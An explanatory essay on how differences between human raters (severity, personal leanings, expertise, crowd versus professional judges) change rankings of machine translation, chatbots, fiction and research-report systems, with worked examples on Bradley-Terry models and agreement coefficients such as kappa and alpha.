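# How differences between human raters change comparisons of text-generation systems

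## How human ratings become a ranking, and where rater differences enter

Natural language generation is the production of ordinary written language by a computer, as in translation programs, summarizers and chatbots. Amidei (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, defines it as converting some input into words, sentences or longer texts, and notes that specialists agree on what the output is but still disagree about what the input can be.

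Most text-generation tasks, such as translating a paragraph or giving advice, have no single correct answer, so researchers who want to know which program writes best usually ask people. They choose a set of inputs (items), such as questions or news articles, and have each competing program (a system) write a text for every item. People (raters) judge the texts, and the researchers use some rule to combine the judgments into a system ranking. Developers use such rankings to decide what to release, and designers of automatic measures use them as the standard their measures should match.

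Even good raters differ. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found that two professional translators who regularly did this kind of rating could score the same translations quite differently. After reading the data, the researchers suspected harshness or leniency more than mistakes, because one translator would mark an error as minor where another marked it as major. Whether such a difference changes the ranking depends on how the study collects and combines its ratings.

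### Three rating formats

On a rating scale, the rater gives each text a number, either for overall quality or for one criterion such as fluency. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences for *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2019). Five-point scales were the most common choice, used in 14 papers, followed by preference judgments, used in 10. The criteria varied more than the scales did. Raters judged fluency in 13 papers, but 25 criteria appeared only once. The median study had four raters and 100 items.

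Averaging each system's scale scores and sorting the averages produces a ranking. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, made a scale from 0 to 100 its main rating format in 2017. Before that, raters ranked five translations of the same sentence, as Knowles (2021) recounts in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. These rankings could show that one system beat another, but not how close either came to a perfect translation.

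In error annotation, raters first look for faults. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert raters mark each faulty stretch of a translation, name the type of error and call it major or minor. The raters don't give a score themselves; a formula computes it from the errors, which have different weights. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, leaves out the error types. Raters mark minor and major errors and then score the whole segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, from 0 to 100. In both methods, a system's result is its average over segments. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls the two methods the de facto gold standards at WMT, but they are expensive. In 2025, 36 teams entered, and according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers could afford human ESA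 ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair. An automatic score decided the places of the rest.

The top averages in such a ranking can be very close. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a human, and varied how many translations appeared on the screen at once. With one on the screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro led a system named Algharb by 80.4 to 80.1, and the human translation came fifth. With two, Algharb led by 86.2 to 85.4. With three, Gemini was ahead again and the human translation came third. Some of that movement is probably chance, but when gaps are this small, differences between raters could easily change the order.

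The third format, pairwise preference, only asks the rater which of two texts for the same item is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses this format. A visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes over scores because they saw no easy way to give so many strangers a common grading standard. The site, now named Arena, still ranks chatbots from such votes and, according to its *FAQ*, counts only those made before the chatbots' names appear.

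The obvious way to summarize votes is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. But a win rate depends on the opposition. A mediocre system that mostly meets weak ones will look strong, and a good system that keeps meeting the champion will look weak. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, deals with this by giving every system a strength s and tying the chance of a win to the gap between two strengths:

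P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 0.5 probability of winning, and a system whose strength is higher by 1 has a probability of about 0.73. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the two odds and predicts 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or about 69 wins in 100, even if nobody compared A with C.

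Software fits the model by searching for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed often, so that those pairs do not dominate the fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena gives a decided vote a weight of 2 and a tie a weight of 1, so a tie counts as half a win for each side.

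Each system's estimated strength has a confidence interval, and Chiang and colleagues rank one system below another only if its interval lies entirely below the other's. By that rule, the sample leaderboard that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, has one clear leader and five models tied for second place.

Those intervals account for chance in which votes came in, but not for a different group of voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists assumptions the model needs, including that comparisons are sampled without bias and that a chain of comparisons links every system to every other. More important for the effect of raters, the basic model gives each system one strength and has no term for the person voting.

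### What goes into one rating

A standard way to study raters is to write each rating as a sum. For one rater's score of one system's text on one item, the sum is:

rating = overall mean + system + item + severity + rater-by-system interaction + rater-by-item effect + noise

The overall mean is the average score in the whole study, and every other term is a departure from it. The system term, which the study is designed to estimate, is how far this system's texts score above or below that average across all the raters who could have been asked. The item term is the difficulty of the input; most systems, for example, translate a weather report better than a pun.

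The severity term is negative for a severe rater, who scores every system low, and positive for a lenient one. The rater-by-system interaction is the difference between how a rater scores a particular system and what their severity alone would lead us to expect. Someone who likes brief answers might give a terse chatbot half a point more than expected from their general leniency, and a wordy one half a point less. The rater-by-item effect is the same kind of difference for a particular input. A translator with strict views on legal style may mark down every translation of a contract, regardless of which system produced it.

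Noise is everything else, such as a misread sentence or a tired afternoon. It is tempting to blame it all on the raters, but Knowles and Lo (2025), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, stress that some errors come from the rating procedure. A rater who sees too little of the surrounding document, for example, may have no way of settling on a definite score. (A system can also be good at some items and bad at others. A fuller model would have a separate term for that; here it falls under noise.)

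Now let one rater judge systems A and B on the same item, and subtract. The overall mean, the item, the rater's severity and the rater-by-item effect are the same in both scores, so they disappear:

A's rating − B's rating = (system A − system B) + (interaction with A − interaction with B) + difference in noise

When every rater judges every system, an overly harsh or lenient rater shifts each system's average by the same amount, so differences in severity do not affect the comparison. The WMT organizers gave this as one reason for putting the same proportion of each system's output into every rater's batch.

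Riley and colleagues distinguish two versions of this arrangement. If a rater sees equally many texts from each system, but on different items, severity cancels but the rater-by-item effect does not. If the rater sees all the systems' texts for the same item, both cancel. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) also advise using the same raters for corresponding sentences where possible, because this makes comparisons between systems more accurate.

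The interaction stays in the equation because, by definition, it differs between A and B. Averaging over many raters helps to the extent that their leanings offset each other, but with four raters, whether they do depends on chance.

Preference votes remove differences in severity, because raters compare two texts instead of scoring them on a scale, but a rater may still lean toward one system. If the noise follows a logistic curve, the chance that a given rater votes for A is the Bradley-Terry formula with that rater's leaning added to the gap in strength. A model with one strength per system then averages those leanings over whoever happened to vote. For example, if one group of voters prefers A 70% of the time and another prefers it 40% of the time, A wins 55% of the votes when both groups cast equal numbers. If the second group casts four votes in every five, A wins only 46% and falls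 behind B, even though the systems and the voters' tastes haven't changed.

The sum simplifies severity to a fixed number of points, but raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Someone whose scores run from 1 to 7 has more influence on an average than someone who stays between 3 and 5. Riley and colleagues raise the same problem for MQM, where harsh raters produce scores of greater magnitude and can dominate the final averages. This imbalance remains even when every rater judges every system.

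### Four raters and two systems

An invented example makes the difference between severity and interaction easier to see. Four raters each score texts by systems A and B, on the same items, and these are their mean scores:

| Rater | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.2 | +0.3 |
| Mean | 4.45 | 4.325 | +0.125 |

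System A leads system B by 0.125 points. The raters differ in severity by far more than that. Rater 2 averages 3.0 over the two systems and rater 4 averages 5.35, a difference almost nineteen times A's lead. This difference doesn't affect the comparison here. If rater 2 added a whole point to every score, both systems' means would rise by 0.25 and A would still lead by 0.125.

Suppose instead that, to save money, the organizers had rater 2 judge only A and rater 4 judge only B. Based on those two raters alone, A scores 3.2 and B scores 5.2, so B leads by 2.0 even though both raters prefer A. If raters 1 and 3 still judge both systems, the error shrinks but B still leads, with a mean of 4.83 to A's 4.1.

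No one could tell from the incomplete scores of raters 2 and 4 what had gone wrong. Knowles describes a similar problem with two raters who score separate sets of sentences. If one rater's average is higher, that rater may be more lenient, or may have had better translations to score, or both. We can distinguish these explanations only if both raters score some of the same material.

Rater 3's average score is 4.5, close to the study average of 4.39, so a check for unusually severe raters would not flag them. But rater 3 prefers B, and by a wider margin than any other rater prefers A. If that margin had been 1.4 points instead of 0.8, B would have led by 0.025 in the full table, even though three of the four raters still preferred A.

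If each rater counted as one vote, A would win three to one in both cases. The rule for combining ratings therefore matters too, because a strong preference can outweigh several mild ones in an average but not in a vote. With a margin this thin, removing one rater, or adding another with rater 3's tastes, could change the gap considerably.

### What agreement coefficients measure

Studies seldom publish a table like the one above. More often they report, if anything, a single number for how well the raters agreed.

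Percentage agreement is the share of texts (or pairs of texts) on which two raters gave the same judgment. It is easy to read, and it can flatter the raters, because two people who both say "A" most of the time will often coincide without paying much attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

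Say two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of texts from systems A and B. Both prefer A's text in 80 pairs and B's in 5. In 10 pairs only the first rater prefers A, and in the remaining 5 only the second does. They agree on 85 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first rater prefers A 90 times and the second 85 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on A with probability 0.90 × 0.85 and on B with probability 0.10 × 0.15, which adds up to 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32.

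That kappa is poor by the usual standards, yet both raters favor system A, one in 90 pairs and the other in 85. Kappa is low because nearly all the votes go to A, which makes chance agreement high and leaves little room for the raters to exceed it. If each rater's votes were split evenly between the systems, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even when some raters skipped some texts, and the user can choose how much a disagreement counts. For plain categories, any mismatch counts fully. For numerical scores, one normally uses the squared difference, so that 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. In the example above, alpha is also about 0.32, but it can differ from kappa because it calculates chance disagreement from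 the pooled judgments of all the raters, while kappa uses each rater's own distribution of judgments.

Different coefficients can lead to opposite conclusions about how well raters agree. Suppose one rater scores five texts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give a text the same score, so percentage agreement is zero and kappa is about −0.19, which is worse than chance. Alpha with squared differences is 0.80. The raters put the texts in the same order, and their correlation is 1, because correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together and ignores a constant offset.

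### Is low agreement a bad sign?

Most human studies of generated text fall short of the usual rules of thumb for rater agreement. The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, whose scale is widely cited, discards data with an agreement coefficient below 0.67 and treats data from 0.67 to 0.8 as tentative. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from 2008 to 2018. Only 24 (18%) reported agreement, with averages of 0.40 for Cohen's kappa and 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha.

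Amidei and colleagues think the rule of thumb is at fault more often than the data. They argue that people bring different knowledge and assumptions to a text, so two raters can hold different and equally valid opinions about how fluent or useful it is. Expecting identical scores is therefore unrealistic, and training raters to produce them could hide differences between readers that developers need to know about. In their view, raters should instead be consistent relative to each other. A strict rater and a lenient one will give different scores, but their scores should still rise and fall together. They therefore want researchers to report a correlation coefficient alongside the agreement coefficient.

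Amidei's thesis gives an example of how hard it can be to tell opinion from error. A short biography gives Frank Zappa's dates as December 21, 1940 to December 4, 1993, and raters must say whether the text clearly answers the question of whether Zappa died at 53. One rater says yes. Another says no, because the reader has to know what dates in brackets mean and do a subtraction. These raters have a real difference of opinion about the word "clearly". But a third rater might say no after getting the subtraction wrong, and that answer would look the same in the data as the second rater's.

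The 2019 paper includes a reanalysis of 5,822 image descriptions, which three experts had scored from 1 to 4 for correctness. Their kappa was 0.52, low enough to discard the ratings, but their Gamma, a correlation for ordered categories, averaged 0.98. Where the experts disagreed, the second tended to score above the first and the third above the second. This is almost purely a difference in severity, and it would have cancelled out in a comparison where all three had judged every system.

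Gamma tends to give high values, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores ties, which are very common on a four-point scale. Krippendorff had earlier objected that correlation only tests whether one rater's scores can predict another's, while agreement requires the scores to be equal. This objection is strong when a study needs the scores themselves, for instance to decide whether a system is good enough to use, but much weaker when the aim is a ranking, which does not require equal scores.

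Correlation over texts has another weakness that seems more serious for rankings, which is that it doesn't measure agreement about systems. If some items are easy and others hard, two raters' scores will rise and fall together for that reason alone, so the scores could correlate well even if the raters prefer different systems. The sign of the correlation also matters. Amidei and colleagues also reanalysed a dataset of automatically generated questions, in which one pair of raters had a perfect negative correlation on one criterion. The paper notes in a footnote that the pair's average over all criteria would be a respectable 0.72 if the minus sign were ignored. Ignoring the sign may be fair when measuring whether the raters follow some pattern, but it would be badly misleading for a ranking, since each of the two would reverse the other's order.

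Riley and colleagues found that raters who agreed little about how systems ranked on a single document agreed fairly well when the rankings covered many documents. They compared pairs of raters using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When each rater ranked the systems on a single document, the average tau was 0.40 for English-to-German translation and 0.29 for English-to-Chinese. When they ranked the systems over all the documents they had both rated, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

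In the main experiment of *Contrastive ESA*, depending on the display, two translators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, and a translator who scored the same translation twice differed from their own first score by 8 to 14. With one translation on the screen, the best and worst systems were about 22 points apart. Yet rankings from random parts of the data resembled the full ranking fairly closely, with a tau of about 0.8. This is weaker evidence than Riley's, because random parts of one dataset share any leanings its raters had.

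The sum of terms predicts both results for noise. A misreading is as likely to hurt A as B, so over hundreds of items the misreadings offset each other and the average stabilizes. Amidei and colleagues are therefore right that a low coefficient for single texts is no reason to reject a ranking.

A rater's leaning toward one system does not shrink as that rater judges more texts. Rater 3 in the table prefers B by 0.8 points, and if rater 3 judged ten times as many texts, the estimate of that preference would only become more exact. Only other raters can offset it. The English-to-German raters may be a real case. A tau of 0.69 among 15 systems means that a typical pair of raters still put roughly 16 of the 105 pairs of systems in opposite orders. It is hard to say how much of this is leaning and how much is leftover noise, because the English-to-German documents came in sets of about 25, against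 about 90 for English-to-Chinese, so a pair of raters probably had fewer documents in common to average over.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates a rater's own inconsistency from differences between raters. The study uses simulated data in which large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) take the place of human raters and score 120 short emails by learners of English. Five runs of the same model with the same instructions gave very consistent scores, with an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. The largest source of error was that different models tended to put the emails in different orders, which repeated runs of one model cannot reduce. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly dependable ordering, one run of one model reached 0.74, five runs of the same model reached 0.78, and one run each of three different models reached 0.87. Kishore chose the variances,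 so the figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to people, because asking the same person again mostly confirms what that person thinks.

High agreement between raters can hide a bias they all share. Kishore also built into the simulation a preference for longer emails that all the model raters shared and the simulated human raters did not. It added 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. No agreement or reliability figure revealed it, and the models' combined scores still matched the human ones well by the usual benchmarks. In terms of the sum, a preference that every rater in the pool shares is part of the system term, not an interaction, because the raters don't differ on it. A system that writes longer text therefore looks better.

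## How expert and non-expert raters rank systems differently

Giving the same texts to a different rater pool may reveal a preference that everyone in the first pool shares. Most such studies compare experts who work with the kind of text in question, such as translators or teachers, with crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through an online platform and usually have no training in the subject. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find, so it matters whether they rank systems the same way as the experts.

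### Professional translators and the crowd

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al.), at the time the largest public study of human ratings of machine translation, collected judgments from new groups of raters on translations that the 2020 WMT competition had already ranked. It covered ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. For Chinese to English, eight sets came from programs and two from human translators. For English to German, seven came from programs and three were human translations.

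Each language pair had three new groups of raters. Crowd workers (70 for Chinese-English, 276 for English-German) scored every segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). Six professional translators used the same scale. Six other professionals marked errors under MQM.

The MQM formula gives a minor error 1 point and a major error, one that could mislead the reader, 5 points. A minor punctuation error counts 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyze gets 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score. A segment with a badly mistranslated verb (major) and two awkward phrases (minor) scores 7. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

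These Chinese-to-English results show each system's rank and, for the new ratings, its mean score in brackets. Lower MQM scores are better.

| System | Original WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 2 (5.09) | 1 (4.34) | 1 (3.43) |
| Human B | 9 | 7 (5.03) | 2 (4.29) | 2 (3.62) |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 (5.04) | 3 (4.03) | 3 (5.03) |
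| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 (4.99) | 4 (4.02) | 4 (5.13) |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 (5.04) | 5 (3.99) | 5 (5.19) |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 (5.07) | 5 (3.99) | 6 (5.20) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 (5.11) | 7 (3.98) | 7 (5.34) |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 (5.07) | 8 (3.97) | 8 (5.41) |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 (4.91) | 9 (3.95) | 9 (5.48) |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 (4.83) | 10 (3.89) | 10 (5.85) |

Human B ranked last of nine in the original evaluation but second of ten under MQM. DiDi's system fell from second to ninth.

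Not all of this can be credited to expertise, because the rating method and what the raters saw also changed. WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference translation instead of the Chinese source, so a good translation could lose points just because its wording differed from the reference. WMT also scored different documents for different systems.

The two 0–6 columns allow a fairer comparison of the two groups of raters. THUNLP came first with the crowd and seventh with the professionals, while Human B rose from seventh to second. Of the 45 possible pairs of systems, the two groups put 17 in opposite orders. Whether the professionals gave scores or marked errors affected the ranking far less than the choice of raters did. Both methods produced the same order, except that marking errors separated Tencent from OPPO. For English-German, only one pair of adjacent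 systems swapped places.

The two 0–6 columns still differ in that the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one. Fewer ratings make the scores noisier. THUNLP fell from first with the crowd to seventh with the professionals, but it was only 0.05 points behind the professionals' top-rated program. With gaps that small, a repeat of either evaluation might well reorder the programs.

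The professionals rated both human translations at least 0.26 points above every program, while all eight programs fell within 0.14 points of each other. The crowd rated Human B below five of the programs. Noise is a poor explanation for this drop, because it makes an average less exact but doesn't pull a good translation's score toward the others.

For English-German, the two groups agreed much better, ranking only 3 of 45 pairs of systems in opposite orders. But the crowd's scores were much closer together, ranging from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

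Two of those three reversals involve Human-P, a human translation that linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. It ranked tenth at WMT and fifth with the crowd workers, but both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every program. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That seems plausible, but the WMT raters who ranked it tenth were researchers and translators, so people with relevant training can apparently underrate a free translation too.

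The professionals also differed in severity. In Chinese-English, the most severe MQM rater gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. This 2.77-point gap was larger than the gap of about 1.8 points between the average program and the average human translator. It had little effect on the ranking because each professional judged all ten versions of each document they received.

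Errors in the human ranking also distort evaluations of automatic metrics. When Freitag and colleagues replaced the WMT scores with MQM scores, the order of the metrics changed completely. The metrics' average rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English-German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese-English.

For Chinese-English, the original ratings could have misled anyone choosing a metric. Older metrics, which mostly check how many words or letters a translation shares with a reference, had an average correlation of 0.51 with those ratings, well above the overall average of 0.31. Their average correlation with MQM was 0.34, below the overall 0.44. These correlations rest on only seven or eight programs per language pair, so the exact values are imprecise. When the comparison included human translations, the average correlation with MQM fell to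 0.12 and 0.16, because the professionals clearly preferred the human translations and the metrics' scores didn't reflect that.

### What experts notice

The crowd may have missed many of the programs' accuracy errors. In the Chinese-English MQM ratings, the programs lost 1.5 times as many points as the human translators for accuracy, but only 1.1 times as many for fluency. A rater who mainly noticed how well the English read would have seen little difference between them. The human translators did worse than the programs on one kind of accuracy error, adding words that were not in the source, perhaps to make the text read better.

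Untrained readers seem to look at form before content. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with texts by GPT-2, an early language model, and 49.9% of the time with texts by its successor, GPT-3, which is no better than chance. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Workers drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

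In Clark and colleagues' study, a short training session changed what people looked at more than it improved their guesses about who wrote a text. After three practice texts with explanations, half of the points people raised were about content, but accuracy rose only to 55%, with no significant gain in any single genre. The study had no expert group, and guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality, so the study is better evidence about what untrained readers pay attention to than about how they would rank systems.

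*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers, who served as the experts. Raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score 200 story openings by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2 from the same prompts. For relevance to the prompt, the teachers gave the human stories 3.82 and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. Crowd workers gave the GPT-2 stories 3.44. Three other groups of crowd workers, on three different days, gave the human stories 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46, so the human stories led by 0.27 on two of the days and by 0.02 on the other.

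The teachers saw no real difference in grammar, where GPT-2's stories scored 4.56 and the human ones 4.50, but they rated the two differently on coherence, relevance and likability. Judging coherence and relevance, at least, requires following what the story is about. About 42% of the ratings came from crowd workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, which is hardly enough time to do that. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on one by GPT-2. They didn't know a machine had written the GPT-2 stories, and they kept trying to work out what the author had meant.

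However, some of the crowd's failure came from the study design. The same three teachers rated both batches, so their severity affected both equally. Each group of crowd workers saw only one batch, so a lenient group could hide a real difference between the two. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new crowd workers a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the human lead on relevance rose to 0.79, compared with 1.28 among the teachers. The human lead on coherence and likability was about two thirds as large as among the teachers. Showing the stories together closed roughly half the gap between crowd workers and teachers without adding any expertise.

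Three teachers is a tiny sample, but three more, hired through a freelance website, also preferred the human stories on everything except grammar. Using crowd workers saved little money, since rating 200 stories cost $144 with them and $187.50 with the first group of teachers.

Non-experts may rate some aspects of text quality well enough. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a finding that crowd workers struggle to judge whether a text is useful or repetitive, but can judge other aspects if researchers interpret the results carefully.

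### Translation by ear

Even crowd workers who pass a screening test still underrate human translations of newer material. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) collected crowd ratings of German-to-English translations from WMT 2022, nine by programs and one by a human. One group read the translations and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Both groups compared the translations with a written English reference.

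The human translation came last by a wide margin in both groups. After adjusting for how harshly each worker scored and how widely their scores varied, it scored −0.12 with the readers and −0.16 with the listeners, while the next-lowest systems scored 0.05 and 0.04. The ranking used only ratings from the workers who passed the quality checks, about one in five, so random clicking is an unlikely explanation. Haq and colleagues suspect that the workers shared the preference for literal translation that Freitag and colleagues described. But they had no expert group, and workers may again have marked down translations that departed from the reference.

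The ranking of the systems was much less stable. PROMT ranked third among readers, first among listeners and tenth in WMT's own crowd evaluation. Lan-Bridge ranked ninth in both new evaluations but first at WMT. WMT had 2,100 judgments per system, while the new evaluations had only about 350 to 550, and a second run of the audio evaluation correlated only weakly with the first. If crowds can disagree this much with each other, a single comparison between a crowd and a group of experts may exaggerate how much expertise matters.

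### Fiction, where the verdict reversed

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had expert and lay readers judge the same pairs of passages. Writers from leading American creative writing programs and three AI models each wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. The expert readers were 28 writers with the same training, who never judged their own passages. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people. Each pair had one human and one AI passage, both unlabeled, and readers chose the one they thought was better written.

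When the models were given only instructions and a few examples, experts preferred the human passages and lay readers preferred the AI ones. The odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among lay readers, where 1 would mean no preference. Because this ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, it exaggerates the difference in percentages. The ratios correspond to experts choosing the AI passage roughly a quarter of the time and lay readers choosing it somewhat more than half the time.

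The lay readers hardly agreed with each other (their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts), but their overall preference for the AI was well beyond chance.

The experts seem to have reacted to a recognizable AI style. They were less likely to choose a passage if detection software rated it as more machine-like, a tendency that was much weaker among lay readers. Measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the effect among experts, and the rest is unexplained.

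The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The software now flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the experts switched to preferring the AI passages for quality. Their estimated chance of choosing the AI passage was 58%, compared with 70% for lay readers. The two groups had preferred different sides in the first comparison, but in the second they differed only in how strongly they preferred the AI passages.

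*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same pattern with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time before the extra training and the AI text 62% of the time after it, while the lay judges preferred the AI text throughout. The two papers have the same number of experts and the same number of imitated authors, so the second may not be independent confirmation. The 2025 study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Its experts also came from the same kind of writing program as the people whose work they judged, and they may have favored a house style.

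*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain such conflicts by treating each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of the text's features, with weights that vary by reader. The readers fell into two main groups, one of which consisted mostly of lay readers and gave the most weight to rich language and readability.

If that is right, the experts may just want different things from fiction rather than be more correct about it. The 2025 study was meant to inform a copyright question, whether AI text could take sales from human authors. General readers are arguably the better raters for that question because they buy most of the books. This is the best argument for lay raters, and it applies wherever lay people are the users and the disagreement is about taste. It is weaker for translation, because a reader who knows no Chinese can't see that a sentence has been mistranslated but would presumably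 want to know. A professional's rating can represent that reader's interests better than the reader's own.

### Emotional support

Advice about personal problems falls between these cases. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer distressed people's Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Two AI raters judged about 9,000 answers and found that the "friend" endorsed the poster's account more often than the "therapist" did, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame.

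Ninety-four lay raters checked a subset of 90 answers for the same behavior, with about three raters per answer. Two raters with clinical training judged 60 of these answers. Both saw endorsement in 30 of them, and a majority of the lay raters also saw it in 18 of those 30 (60%). The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, scoring the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A ranking based on lay raters' helpfulness scores would therefore treat the versions as nearly equal, even though they differ in a way that a clinician might care about.

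The evidence is limited. With 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). They didn't score helpfulness, so we don't know whether they would have ranked the versions differently overall. Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement can be the right response, for instance to someone who really has suffered unfair treatment.

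An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), supports this. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a response dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A single crowd worker was enough for a conversation to count toward the 48%, so a majority vote among the crowd would probably have removed many of these misreadings.

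### How much expertise is enough?

Experts' rankings may also depend on how well they know the exact question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using six systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. They had five raters, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each computer science question, the raters read and ranked reports from three of the systems, which took about 45 to 50 minutes.

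In the first part, the researchers assigned 200 questions at random, and two experts ranked three reports for each question, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare. The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. Guessing would give about 33%, since there were three possible verdicts (one report, the other, or a tie). Agreement depended heavily on which systems were compared, at 73.1% for a strong system against a weak one and 55.3% for the two best.

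The study mainly tested an automatic judge, a language model that scored each report on how much of the expected answer it covered, how relevant its paragraphs were, and how well its citations supported its claims. The judge matched the experts' overall preference on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts matched each other. The tau between its system ranking and the experts' was 0.40. Both rankings had the same systems first and last, but the judge placed Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second, while the experts placed it fifth. The researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike, which may have hurt Elicit's.

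Hwang and colleagues then varied how well the experts knew the questions. In the near-expert condition, four of the five raters each took five existing questions in or near their own field, which produced 60 pairs. In the deep-expert condition, all five raters each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, which produced 75 pairs. Because the raters were largely the same people in both conditions, differences in personality can't explain much of the result.

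The automatic judge agreed with the near-experts' overall preference on 65.0% of pairs and with the deep experts' on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of the field, but not for a specialist. When the experts marked irrelevant passages, however, the judge agreed more often with the deep experts (54.7% of pairs) than with the near-experts (43.3%).

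These differences are too small to distinguish from chance with samples of this size. The overall figures are 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, a gap of about 8 points. Chance would often produce a gap that large even if every pair were independent, and pairs from the same question are not. The two conditions also used different questions, and the second replaced Elicit with another system. Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement, so removing it should raise the judge's agreement with the deep experts, but the new system could have introduced other disagreements.

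A follow-up gives somewhat better support. The experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. Near-experts and deep experts stood by their original answers about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, near-experts were more willing to adopt the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), though the passages came from only 20 reports and a handful of people.

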